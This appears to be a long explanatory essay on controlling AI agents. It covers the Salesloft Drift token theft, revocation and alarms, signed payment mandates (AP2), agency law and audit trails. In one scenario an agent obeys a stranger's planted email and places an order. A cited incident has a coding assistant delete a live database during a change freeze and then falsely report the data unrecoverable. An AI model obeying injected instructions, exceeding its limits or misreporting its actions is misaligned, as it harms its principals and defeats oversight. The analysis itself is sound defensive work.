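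Most of these powers also leave part of the agent's activity or its effects in place. If the developer refuses the vendor's requests at 02:00, the purchasing agent can't choose any further actions, but its token still works and the supplier still accepts the queued order at 02:10. If the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer can't stop the agent. If a payment network blocks the firm's card, the money doesn't move, but the firm may still owe it. A court order takes effect only when someone with the technical power to carry it out obeys it.

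### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, several of these holders had to act on the same set of stolen credentials. Drift is an AI chatbot, made by the sales-software company Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. It held tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Thieves took the tokens and used them directly, without the chatbot misbehaving. The theft affected more than 700 organisations, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms.

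According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The dates below come from those notices, Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, and an account from Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company that used Drift.

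| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Thieves begin copying data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | They copy Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
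| 27 August | Salesforce disables its connection to Drift |
| 28 August | Google revokes the Drift email tokens, and Salesforce disables all Salesloft apps |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back |

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a problem that day, twelve days after the thefts began. Faster revocation would not have shortened those twelve days, because nobody had yet decided to revoke. At Cloudflare, the thieves first logged in on 12 August and finished on 17 August, three days before Salesloft's announcement. An alarm could have caught them in the five days before the main theft. Security specialist Joshua Wright, quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), says that attacks with legitimate tokens often escape notice because the attacker stays within access that the victim has already granted.

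The revocation on 20 August was also too narrow. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Eight days later Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google then revoked the email tokens itself, nineteen days after the thieves had used them.

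#### What customers had to do themselves

Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens for all its customers at once by replacing the keys that identified Drift. It could not invalidate API keys this way if customers had created them at other services and pasted them into Drift. Each customer had to log in to those services and revoke the keys there, as Clari/Salesloft instructed.

Customers could judge the urgency only from what Salesloft told them. On 20 August, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security points out that the notice did not indicate that anyone had stolen the tokens. Cloudflare did not know at the time that the notice concerned its own data.

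Workday, a business-software company, also learned of the problem on 23 August, then disconnected the app and invalidated Drift's tokens. Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, revoked its client secrets and removed Salesloft's software. But Salesloft could do nothing about the credentials that customers had sometimes pasted into Cloudflare support cases while asking for help. A search of the stolen text turned up 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare had issued those tokens, so it could replace them all itself, and it found no suspicious use of any of them.

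FINRA notified member firms that used Salesloft or an affected vendor and urged them to disconnect the software and replace exposed credentials. It did not revoke any credentials itself, and its alert expressly created no new legal requirements.

### What a broad stop costs

On 28 August Salesforce cut off every Salesloft product, including the main sales platform, which is separate from Drift. Sales staff could still make calls and send emails from the platform, but Clari/Salesloft listed a good deal that stopped:

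- activity no longer reached customers' Salesforce records;
- nobody could import records from Salesforce;
- automated steps that relied on updates from Salesforce did not run; and
- sales forecasts were unavailable or out of date.

Salesloft's own AI agents kept working from the last data they had received before the connection was cut. Revoking access to a data source can have this awkward side effect, and an agent that writes to customers from old records may pursue someone who cancelled yesterday. Before reconnecting each customer, Salesloft also had to reconcile two sets of records that no longer matched.

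Mandiant eventually found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance in the main platform. Salesforce couldn't have known that on 28 August, when the investigation was just beginning, so the broad stop was a reasonable precaution even though it interrupted many connections that turned out to be sound. Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce later restored the other products before Drift.

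Stopping a single agent can also do damage if it is halfway through a job. Suppose an agent is moving supplier records to a new database and deletes each old record before writing the new one. Stopping it between the two steps loses a record. Its designers can reverse the order or have the agent halt only between records, but a hijacked agent must not choose when it halts. For that case, the firm needs an immediate stop and a backup of the records.

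#### Using revocation against a rival

Security can be a pretext for shutting somebody out. Suppose the supplier starts selling its own ordering agent and then refuses calls from all other agents, citing unusual activity. From outside, this looks the same as an honest response to an attack. A vendor in a billing dispute could also suspend the agent that runs a customer's warehouse, and the customer might pay a bill it doesn't owe because a day without deliveries would cost more.

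It is more practical to let the holder of a revocation power act at once and justify its decision soon afterwards than to require a hearing before every revocation, which would not help at two in the morning. A contract could require the supplier to state its reason within an hour, limit the stop to the agents it suspects, and restore access after two days unless someone outside its sales department confirms the threat. The supplier might have to reveal something about how it detects attacks, and it will sometimes have to readmit an agent it still distrusts.

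### Stopping an agent with nobody on duty

#### Triggers

An automatic trigger revokes access when a stated condition occurs. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes a trigger that guards against someone replacing the approved model. The agent has to present a signed manifest that gives its model's identifier, version and provider, and a separate program checks that the loaded model matches. If the check fails, the agent immediately loses the ability to take high-impact actions, and the system starts a revocation. An agent that nobody had tampered with would also fail if an engineer updated the model and forgot to update the manifest.

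A trigger is most useful when it checks for something that properly working agents almost never do. Drift's traffic was supposed to come only from a published list of internet addresses, so a customer could have rejected its token when it was used from any other address. Nobody has to judge whether a request looks odd under that rule, but it blocks legitimate requests if the vendor starts using a new address without telling its customers.

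#### Spending limits

A limit caps the loss without anyone having to decide whether the agent is compromised. If the purchasing agent may spend $5,000 a night, a hijacker can spend no more than that, provided the limit applies to the night's total as well as to each order. An agent that reads confidential files would instead need a cap on the number of records it can export. But an intruder who knows a fixed limit can stay under it. Before copying Cloudflare's support cases, the thieves queried Salesforce for its usage limits and learned how much they could take without attracting attention.

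#### Expiry unless renewed

A mandate can lapse unless a person renews it, say every 90 days. Heartbeats apply the same rule to credentials, with renewal every few seconds. The rule stops an agent even if everybody has forgotten it. It also stops a useful agent whose owner is on holiday, so the firm needs a deputy who can renew the mandate and a warning well before the deadline.

#### An on-call owner

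For decisions that need a person, the firm can name one for each shift. That person needs permission to suspend the agent without waking its manager, enough information to judge the alarm, and a backup in case they don't answer. The firm also has to decide beforehand what happens if neither responds. Leaving a purchasing agent suspended until morning would probably be safest, but an agent that controls refrigeration might have to keep running under tighter limits.

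### Why most alarms can be false

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 2,000 agents, and attackers compromise two of them each day. An automatic alarm checks every agent once a day. It detects 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Alarm stops the agent | Agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 2 compromised agents | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,998 sound agents | About 20 | About 1,978 |

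The alarm therefore stops about 20 sound agents a day and fewer than two compromised ones, so only about one stop in twelve is correct. Most stops are wrong because sound agents outnumber compromised ones 999 to 1, not because the detector is especially bad.

The alarm leads to about 11 wrongful stops for each correct one, so using it to revoke credentials automatically is worthwhile only if a correct stop prevents more than about 11 times the loss that a wrongful stop causes. That is likely for an agent that can transfer money and unlikely for one that drafts meeting notes.

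The number of false alarms also depends on how often the alarm runs. If it checked every hour with the same 1% error rate, and the errors were independent, about 428 sound agents would set it off at least once on any given day. A vendor's claim of "1% false alarms" means little unless the vendor states the period it covers.

A stricter alarm might detect only 70% of compromised agents but wrongly flag just 0.1% of sound ones. Each day, it would stop about two sound agents instead of 20 and miss an average of 0.4 more compromised ones. The stricter alarm is better unless a missed compromise does more harm than about 45 wrongful stops. The company could also keep the sensitive alarm but give it a milder effect, such as holding new purchases until a second check, and fully revoke credentials only if that check confirms the compromise.

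#### Alarm fatigue

The on-call owner at this company receives about 22 alarms a day, 20 of them false. She may soon learn to restore each agent without investigating, much as people who face constant approval requests learn to press "allow". The two compromised agents would then be running again within minutes, and the records would show that a person had cleared them.

Requests for approval add to the same load. On 25 August 2025 Salesforce announced that its customer-service agents would ask for confirmation before more actions, including cancelling orders and resetting passwords, to reduce the risk from planted instructions. It told customers to expect more frequent requests. A company can check whether its staff still read alarms and requests by occasionally inserting harmless tests and counting how many they miss.

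### The agent whose sponsor has left

A sponsor is the named person who justifies an agent's existence and answers questions about it. Suppose a purchasing manager who sponsors a parts-ordering agent resigns, and the firm closes her account that evening. If the agent logs in with its own credentials, it keeps ordering parts. Its alarms go to her closed mailbox, and nobody left at the firm knows what limits she intended. The IT department can stop the agent but hesitates, because nobody knows what else would stop with it.

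If the agent was using her personal login instead, closing the account stops it immediately. That may be just as unwelcome if nobody learns about the agent until the warehouse runs out of bearings.

To retire an agent that has no sponsor, the firm can first appoint a temporary sponsor. That person can look through recent calls to see which services the agent uses, then suspend it for a day and wait for complaints. If payroll turns out to depend on the agent, the suspension is easy to reverse. A day may be too short, though, for an agent that runs only at the end of the quarter.

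Preventing agents from losing their owners takes less work than dealing with ownerless agents later. The firm can link its staff records to its list of agents, so that when an employee resigns, someone else must take over each of their agents by a deadline or let it expire. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, a guide for compliance teams, recommends withholding access to live systems from any agent for which the firm can't name an owner. The guide assigns ownership to the team that deployed the agent, not the team that built the service the agent calls.

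### How organisations manage agent credentials

Many organisations appear to lack these arrangements. Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reports an online survey from August and September 2025 that drew 383 responses from IT and security professionals. The accompanying announcement, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), reports that 78% of organisations had no "documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities" and just over 16% did not track the creation of such identities. After a possible exposure, 24% took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential.

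The 78% is less alarming than it first appears because it includes firms that follow an unwritten routine. Most respondents also counted service accounts, API keys and chatbots as AI identities, so their answers were not only about agents. Similarly, 51% of respondents named unclear ownership as one of their most significant problems, but that figure does not measure how many agents have no owner. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing these identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance analysed the answers.

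Postman, which makes tools for building and using APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. According to Control Institute, a quarter of organisations had agents calling their APIs in live use, and about three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other programs. Fewer than a quarter kept a list of agents or monitored what they did, and only 9% had a process for retiring one. Postman has a commercial interest too, since it sells Passport, a product for controlling agents' access to APIs. *Enterprises* (Chehab, 2026), a post on the company's blog, promotes it.

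In Postman's survey, 43.2% of organisations that design their software around APIs let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23% of the others. The gap could partly reflect who answered, because executives and directors made up more of the API-centred group and may not know what their teams do.

A survey by 1Password, which sells password-management software, found that 40% of developers gave agents access that nobody revoked when the task ended. All three sponsors profit from concern about credentials and relied on what people reported about their own workplaces. The surveys are better evidence that these practices are common than of their exact rates.

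Shared credentials are especially hard to revoke in an emergency. If the purchasing agent uses the same key as the firm's invoicing program and its website, revoking the key would interrupt all three. The on-call owner has to decide whether a suspected fault in the agent justifies interrupting the other two, and the agent can keep buying while she decides.

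## Who authorised the action

On another night, the purchasing agent orders 200 bearings of the wrong size for the packing line. The IT department says the order was authorised, because the agent presented a valid token. Finance agrees, because the part, the supplier and the price were all within the purchasing manager's mandate. The manager says she never authorised it. All three may be right, because they are using "authorised" in different senses.

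An action is *permitted* if the agent's credential allows it, *covered* if it falls within the mandate, and *wanted* if the principal would have agreed to it had she known what the agent was about to do. An order that the manager places herself usually meets all three tests, but one that an agent places from last week's instructions may fail at least one of them.

### Four cases in which the senses come apart

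| Case | Permitted | Covered | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bearings, within budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| An order prompted by a stranger's email | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Conflicting instructions from two departments | Yes | Yes | By one department |
| The order accepted after revocation | When sent, but not when accepted | Probably | Nobody knows until the manager wakes |

The manager had asked for "more bearings for the packing line". Her mandate lists two types, the 6205 for 25-millimetre shafts and the 6206 for 30-millimetre shafts. The line takes the 6205, but the agent ordered the 6206 at $9 each. Checking the token or the spending limit could not have caught the mistake, because nobody had recorded which machine takes which bearing.

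It is hard to establish afterwards what a principal wanted. If the price of bearings fell by a third the next day, a manager might be inclined to remember wanting fewer. Her original message and past orders are better evidence than her recollection.

In the email case, the agent is checking its inbox for delivery dates when it finds a message from an unknown sender telling AI assistants to reorder 500 filters, and it places the order. The sender has no authority over the agent, but the order goes out under the manager's authority. Her mandate covers the order if the filters are on her list and the total is under her limit. If the message also gives a new delivery address, whether the mandate still covers the order depends on whether she restricted where goods may be sent.

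Purchasing and maintenance share the stock-checking agent, and only twenty bearings are left. Purchasing tells the agent to reserve them for the packing line, while maintenance wants them for a broken conveyor. Each department's mandate lets the agent reserve stock. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and personal tasks. Separate credentials for each department would show whose instruction the agent was following, but the firm would still have to decide who gets the bearings.

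The fourth case is the order that the agent queued at 01:55 and the supplier accepted at 02:10. The alarm revoked the agent's credential in between, but revoking a credential does not necessarily end the mandate behind it. The manager was asleep and had not withdrawn the mandate.

### Testing an action against a mandate

A valid credential shows that somebody authorised the agent, but Yossif (2026) argues in *Problem Statement*, a July submission to the IETF, that it does not show that anybody authorised the particular action. The person sets her limits at one time, the agent acts at another, and normally nothing connects the two. An OAuth scope that lets an agent place orders covers both a $40 order and a $40,000 order. A log doesn't show that the action was authorised either, because the system that acted writes the log itself, after the action has taken effect.

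Yossif's remedy starts with a mandate, in the form of data, that the person signs. It might name the permitted operations and counterparties, a maximum value and a period of validity. An action beyond a hard limit always fails, while one beyond an escalating limit goes back to the person for a decision. For the purchasing agent, the list of suppliers might be a hard limit and $1,500 per order an escalating one. The $1,800 bearing order would then have waited until morning, when the manager might have noticed the part number or pressed "allow" without reading the order.

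The submission lists six requirements for any solution:

1. A cryptographic link ties the action's details to the limits the person signed.
2. Someone other than the agent can check the action and always reach the same verdict.
3. If the check fails or cannot run, the action does not count as authorised.
4. The check leaves evidence that an outsider can verify without trusting the system that acted.
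5. The method works with any agent framework or message format.
6. The person decides borderline cases without having to approve everything.

Yossif's second requirement is that the same action and the same mandate give the same verdict at any verifier. This is hard to meet because the verdict also depends on what the agent has already spent and whether the person has revoked the mandate. If the mandate allows $5,000 a month, one $3,000 order is within the limit, but a second order of that size in the same month exceeds it. A verifier therefore needs a current record of spending and revocation, and two suppliers with different copies of that record could reach different verdicts on identical orders.

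Yossif submitted the document as an individual, so it has no formal standing at the IETF. It also proposes no mechanism. A solution that met all six requirements would show that a mandate covered an action, but it would still have accepted the wrong bearings if they had cost a little less.

### Turning plain instructions into rules

People rarely give agents exact instructions. South and colleagues consider a shopper who pastes her card details into an agent's prompt and asks it to keep to a budget. Whether the agent does so depends on the model behaving reliably and resisting attack. They propose translating plain-language permissions into access-control rules that people can audit and systems can apply to web requests, computer use and conversations between agents.

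Suppose the manager writes, "Keep the packing line supplied with bearings this month. Use our regular suppliers, don't go mad on price, and ask me about anything unusual."

| Her words | A possible rule | What somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|
| "bearings" for "the packing line" | Part 6205 only | Whether an equivalent from another maker will do |
| "this month" | Expires at midnight on the 31st | Whether she meant thirty days |
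| "our regular suppliers" | Three named companies | Whether a company last used two years ago is regular |
| "don't go mad on price" | $12 each and $5,000 in total | Both figures |
| "anything unusual" | Ask her about orders above $1,500 | Whether a new delivery address is also unusual |

A language model can draft the middle column, but it may guess the answers to the questions in the last column. If it wrongly writes "6206" in the first row, ordinary software will enforce that mistake. The manager therefore needs to approve the drafted rules, because approving her own sentence again wouldn't reveal the mistake. She could also test the draft on last year's orders to see which it would have refused.

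The service an agent connects to also benefits from seeing the limits. South and colleagues describe a physician whose text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials that don't list its limitations. The portal therefore treats the agent as if it had a physician's abilities and gives it access to every record, including a video assessment it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat. If the credentials had stated that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have requested human review of the assessment.

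### A purchase with the buyer absent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed mandates to shopping. Google created it and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, distinguishes purchases in which the buyer approves the final cart from those in which she approves only a set of conditions and then leaves.

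AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a buyer who wants one pair of limited-edition sneakers from a named shop for no more than $200. With the buyer absent, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the acceptable items, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate sets the maximum amount and the payee.
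2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows her both drafts. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Both contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
3. She leaves. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs a record of the cart.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key, one for this cart and one for this payment. A digital fingerprint of the merchant's record ties the two together.
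5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as the buyer's digital wallet. The provider checks the payment against her limits and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks the cart against her conditions.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment mandate and handles the payment. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

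The merchant receives the mandate about the goods, and the wallet, the processor and the payment network (if it takes part) receive the mandate about the money. The network can verify that the agent spent $199 at a permitted shop without learning that it bought sneakers. The agent must also reveal only the conditions relevant to the purchase, so the merchant need not learn which other shops the buyer allowed.

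#### What the limits catch

A mandate that named only part 6205 would have blocked the order for the wrong bearings, because the merchant must refuse a cart that breaks any condition. It must also refuse if it does not recognise a condition, and it can call the buyer back if the request is too vague to fill. But the agent drafts the mandate, and if it had written "6206" and the manager had signed without noticing, every later check would have passed.

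AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent planted instructions, so AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. An agent that obeys a stranger's email can still make bad purchases, but only from the permitted shops and within the permitted amount. To stop it from using one mandate for several purchases, the ordinary code around the model must not sign another purchase until it has a receipt showing that the last one was rejected. Wallets, networks and processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but the documentation does not require them to. If attackers control the signing code as well as the model, the $200 limit may therefore apply to each purchase rather than to the total.

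The limits also work only if everyone reads the amounts in the same unit. The documentation defines the maximum amount in whole cents, and its sample mandate writes $200 as 20000. But the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would raise the buyer's limit from $200 to $20,000.

#### Changing her mind

AP2 recommends making an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the one in the sample data lasts an hour. Shopping agents should also give buyers a way to manage their active mandates. The checks that version 0.2 sets out for merchants and payment firms cover signatures, fingerprints and limits, but not whether the buyer has cancelled. A buyer who cancels after ten minutes therefore depends on the agent to stop using the mandate, even if she cancelled because the agent was misbehaving. Developers could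 add a pointer to a published status list, since AP2 allows extra fields, but the merchant would have to check the list.

#### What the record proves in a dispute

If the buyer disputes the purchase, an investigator can put the mandates and receipts together, recompute the fingerprints and test the cart against the conditions. A successful check shows which conditions somebody signed, what the merchant offered, what the agent accepted and whether the purchase stayed within the limits.

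AP2 describes two arrangements for signing mandates. In one, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after obtaining the buyer's consent. The record then proves only that the company vouched for her consent, and she may be in dispute with that company. In the other, the buyer signs with a credential from an issuer outside the agent, which is better evidence that she consented. Neither arrangement shows whether she understood what was on the screen, or whether a stranger's message led the agent to choose the product.

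Someone also has to collect the record. Her bank might get the payment mandate through the network, but it would have to get the checkout mandate from the merchant or the agent, and version 0.2 has no automated way to request it. This version also doesn't cover cases where a shopping agent passes its mandate to another agent.

### Who bears a disputed card purchase

AP2 supplies evidence and leaves the rules about who pays to the payment networks. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists what fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need to know: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. An agent can stay within those bounds and still buy the wrong goods, and somebody then has to pay to return them.

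The card networks are working on evidence of authorisation. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing the payment specifications. Adams reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (September 2026) that both companies had released products for managing the risks of agents and were working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments. The framework would let the parties to a payment find out what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

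In late 2026, there was still debate over who pays when an AI agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at The Clearing House's annual conference in November discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* describes Mastercard preparing for such an agent and treats accountability for it as a question business leaders have yet to settle.

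Existing law partly answers this question. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act generally limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It defines this as use by another person who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A shopper who gave her agent the card and received the sneakers would have difficulty showing that the purchase was unauthorised, even if she wanted a different pair. The definition also assumes that a person used the card. Both problems come from the older law of agency.

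### Actual and apparent authority

The usual summary of American agency law is the Restatement, which is written by legal scholars and often followed by courts but is not legislation. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes it to act that way. It has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that the two differ in whose belief matters.

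Suppose the firm employed a human night buyer, and she bought the wrong bearings. Under the rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, her actual authority would depend on what she knew the manager meant by the instruction or, if she didn't know, on how a reasonable person in her position would have understood the words in context. If she had ordered 6205s for that line every month for a year, she would have no actual authority to order 6206s, but she might if she were in her first week.

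Actual authority therefore falls between "covered" and "wanted". It depends on context as well as the listed limits, but not on wishes that the manager never communicated.

Even if the experienced buyer lacked actual authority, the firm would probably have to pay. It had put her in charge of orders and paid for earlier ones, so the supplier could reasonably believe she was entitled to place this one, even if the firm had set limits that the supplier didn't know about. If the supplier had read those limits in a signed mandate, it could not reasonably believe she was allowed to exceed them. Signed mandates can therefore protect a firm legally as well as technically.

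#### Authority that outlasts revocation

A principal can revoke a legal agent's actual authority at any time, with narrow exceptions, but the revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

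The principal therefore has to tell people that the agent's authority has ended. An old contracts treatise, Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, extends this duty to everyone who has dealt with the agent and to anyone else likely to be deceived because they knew of the arrangement. If a firm dismisses its night buyer without telling her suppliers, it may have to pay for what she orders the next day.

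When an alarm revokes a token, the credential may stop working before the agent or the supplier learns of the revocation. But under the law of agency, authority may continue until they do.

### The 02:10 order

If the law treats the purchasing agent like a human buyer, its order is an offer under ordinary contract rules, and the supplier's acceptance makes a contract. The firm can normally withdraw the offer before the supplier accepts it, but the withdrawal has to reach the supplier.

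The agent acted at 01:55. If the order was within the mandate, the agent had actual authority at that moment, and the alarm five minutes later did not remove that authority retroactively. The alarm also did not withdraw the offer, because revoking a buyer's authority does not cancel orders the buyer has already sent.

| Situation when the supplier accepts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The order was within the mandate, and the supplier has heard nothing | The firm is bound through actual authority |
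| The order broke a limit that the supplier did not know about | The firm is probably bound through apparent authority |
| The order broke a limit in a mandate that the supplier had received | The firm is probably not bound, unless it ratifies the order |
| The firm told the supplier at 02:05 that it was withdrawing the order | There is no contract |
| The supplier's system received only a "session revoked" event at 02:05 | Unclear |

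The last situation is uncertain because a session can also end for harmless reasons, such as a changed password. A supplier that receives a dozen such events a week might reasonably keep processing orders that arrived earlier. The firm would have a stronger case if the event listed a suspected compromise as the reason, or if the contract required the supplier to hold pending orders after any revocation. The firm is safer if its alarm sends two messages, one revoking the credential and one withdrawing every order the supplier has not yet accepted.

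A firm that stays silent can also be liable under estoppel, a rule that protects people who rely on an appearance of authority. Under the American Law Institute's version, this may happen if the firm knows that a supplier believes an order is on the firm's account and may act on that belief, but takes no reasonable steps to correct it. The supplier must also have justifiably acted on the belief in a way that leaves it worse off, for example by cutting parts to size. The rule's drafters did not have to consider whether a firm "knew" anything at 02:00, when only its software had noticed a problem.

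#### Approval in the morning

Ratification lets a principal approve an act afterwards, with the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. If the 02:10 order broke a limit that the supplier knew about, the manager could still review it later that morning and tell the supplier to go ahead.

She can also ratify by conduct. If the firm installs the parts knowing how the order came about, it will have difficulty refusing to pay. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the material facts, so a warehouse worker who unpacks the box without knowing about the alarm has probably not committed the firm. The manager must ratify the whole order or none of it, and she cannot ratify it if the supplier withdraws first.

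Ratification settles whether the firm is bound by the 01:55 order. The agent still acted outside its mandate when it placed that order, and the firm needs to know why.

### Is software a legal agent?

A basic objection to this analysis is that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function", as Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law. The Restatement likewise defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act and owes the principal loyalty.

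Many rules of agency law make little sense for software. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and courts have no settled way to examine the beliefs of a purchasing program. A person who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, but a purchasing program that delegates to a stock-checking program cannot be responsible to anyone for what it does. A human agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must tell both sides and deal fairly with them. Programmers can build software that sends such a notice, but the duty to send it has to fall on someone other than the software.

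Lawmakers have answered the objection for contracts without making software a legal agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. If the supplier's ordering system is also automatic, the two systems can therefore have formed the 02:10 contract while everyone at both companies was asleep.

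Section 14 does not settle who is bound by the contract. The federal law on electronic signatures explicitly protects contracts formed by electronic agents only where the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Between the parties to a contract, the 2024 model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, attributes a system's actions by whatever procedure the parties have agreed, and otherwise to the person who uses the system to take those actions. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

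Under this approach, the purchasing agent is the firm's tool, and its order is the firm's own message. That can leave the firm worse off than if it had employed a human buyer. A human buyer who exceeds a private limit lacks actual authority, so the supplier has to show that it reasonably believed the buyer had authority. With a tool, a court might decide that the private limit has no effect on the order.

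The UNCITRAL model law makes an exception for surprising actions. The other party may not rely on an action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that. A supplier that sells the firm twenty filters a month should question an order for 500. If the supplier planted the email that prompted the order, it cannot plausibly claim to have been misled. The exception would not cover the order for the wrong bearings, because the supplier would have no reason to be surprised by an order for 200 of them at the usual price.

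The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides a narrower way out of a transaction. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction if the program had no way for her to prevent or correct the error. This helps a person who types 200 instead of 20 on a website with no confirmation page, but not the purchasing manager, whose own agent made the mistake.

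## Who decided, and what the records can show

The purchasing manager's mandate authorised both the 6205 and the 6206 bearings. Nobody at the firm decided on the 6206, which was the wrong one, because software chose it at night while everyone was asleep. Authorising an action means setting limits that allow it, while deciding on it means choosing it over the alternatives.

In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the simplest description of such cases is that the AI decided, because it pursued a goal and adjusted to the facts it found, and no person made the choice. They expect some readers to call the agent a mere tool instead. An investigator can set that dispute aside at first, because either way she needs to find out what led the agent to order the 6206 instead of the 6205.

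### What shaped the choice

| Influence | Who controls it | What a log can capture |
|---|---|---|
| The request for "more bearings" | The manager | Her exact words |
| The parts list and spending limit | The firm, as deployer | The settings in force, if the firm keeps old versions |
| Built-in instructions, memory and tools | Mostly the vendor | The software version, and the instructions if the vendor discloses them |
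| The model's training | The model's developer | The model's name and version, but not which training examples mattered |
| Text the agent read that night | Whoever wrote it | A copy, if the software saved one |

A log can contain all the inputs without showing which one most influenced the agent's choice. The firm can test an input's influence by repeating the job with only that input changed. Suppose the supplier's catalogue listed the 6206 first under "packing machinery". The firm runs the request 100 times with the original page, and the agent orders the 6206 in 70 of them. With the two entries swapped, it orders the 6206 in five of 100 runs. The sequence of the entries therefore explains most of the choices of the 6206, although it could have this effect only because the manager's message was vague. The test requires copies of everything the agent read and the same model, which the developer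 may have withdrawn by the time anybody complains.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, though asking for it is quicker. When the manager asks in the morning why it chose the 6206, the model generates new text from whatever records it has. In a new session, it may have only records she could read herself. It can give a sensible reason that played no part in the choice.

Agents also give false accounts of simpler matters. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. But they also cite Plunkett and colleagues as finding that language models can reliably discover their own goals through introspection. An agent's explanation may therefore be a useful lead. If the agent reports that it followed a note in the catalogue, someone can look for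 the note.

### What a usable record needs

A traveller asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Each company's log may show an ordinary booking, so she can't tell which of the three agents went wrong. This example comes from *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a September draft that proposes how separate organisations could keep records that fit together.

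In their design, the user's system, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. Every record contains the same trace number and a reference to an earlier event. For the order that the supplier accepted after the spending alarm, the trail might look like this:

| Time | Type of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Previous week | Interaction | The manager approves the mandate |
| 01:40 | Authorization transition | The agent gains permission to place orders until 02:40 |
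| 01:50 | Delegation | The agent lets the stock-checker count parts until 02:20 |
| 01:55 | Action | The agent sends the order |
| 02:00 | Authorization transition | The alarm removes the permission to place orders |
| 02:10 | Service | The supplier accepts the order |

An investigator could then work through the order in five steps:

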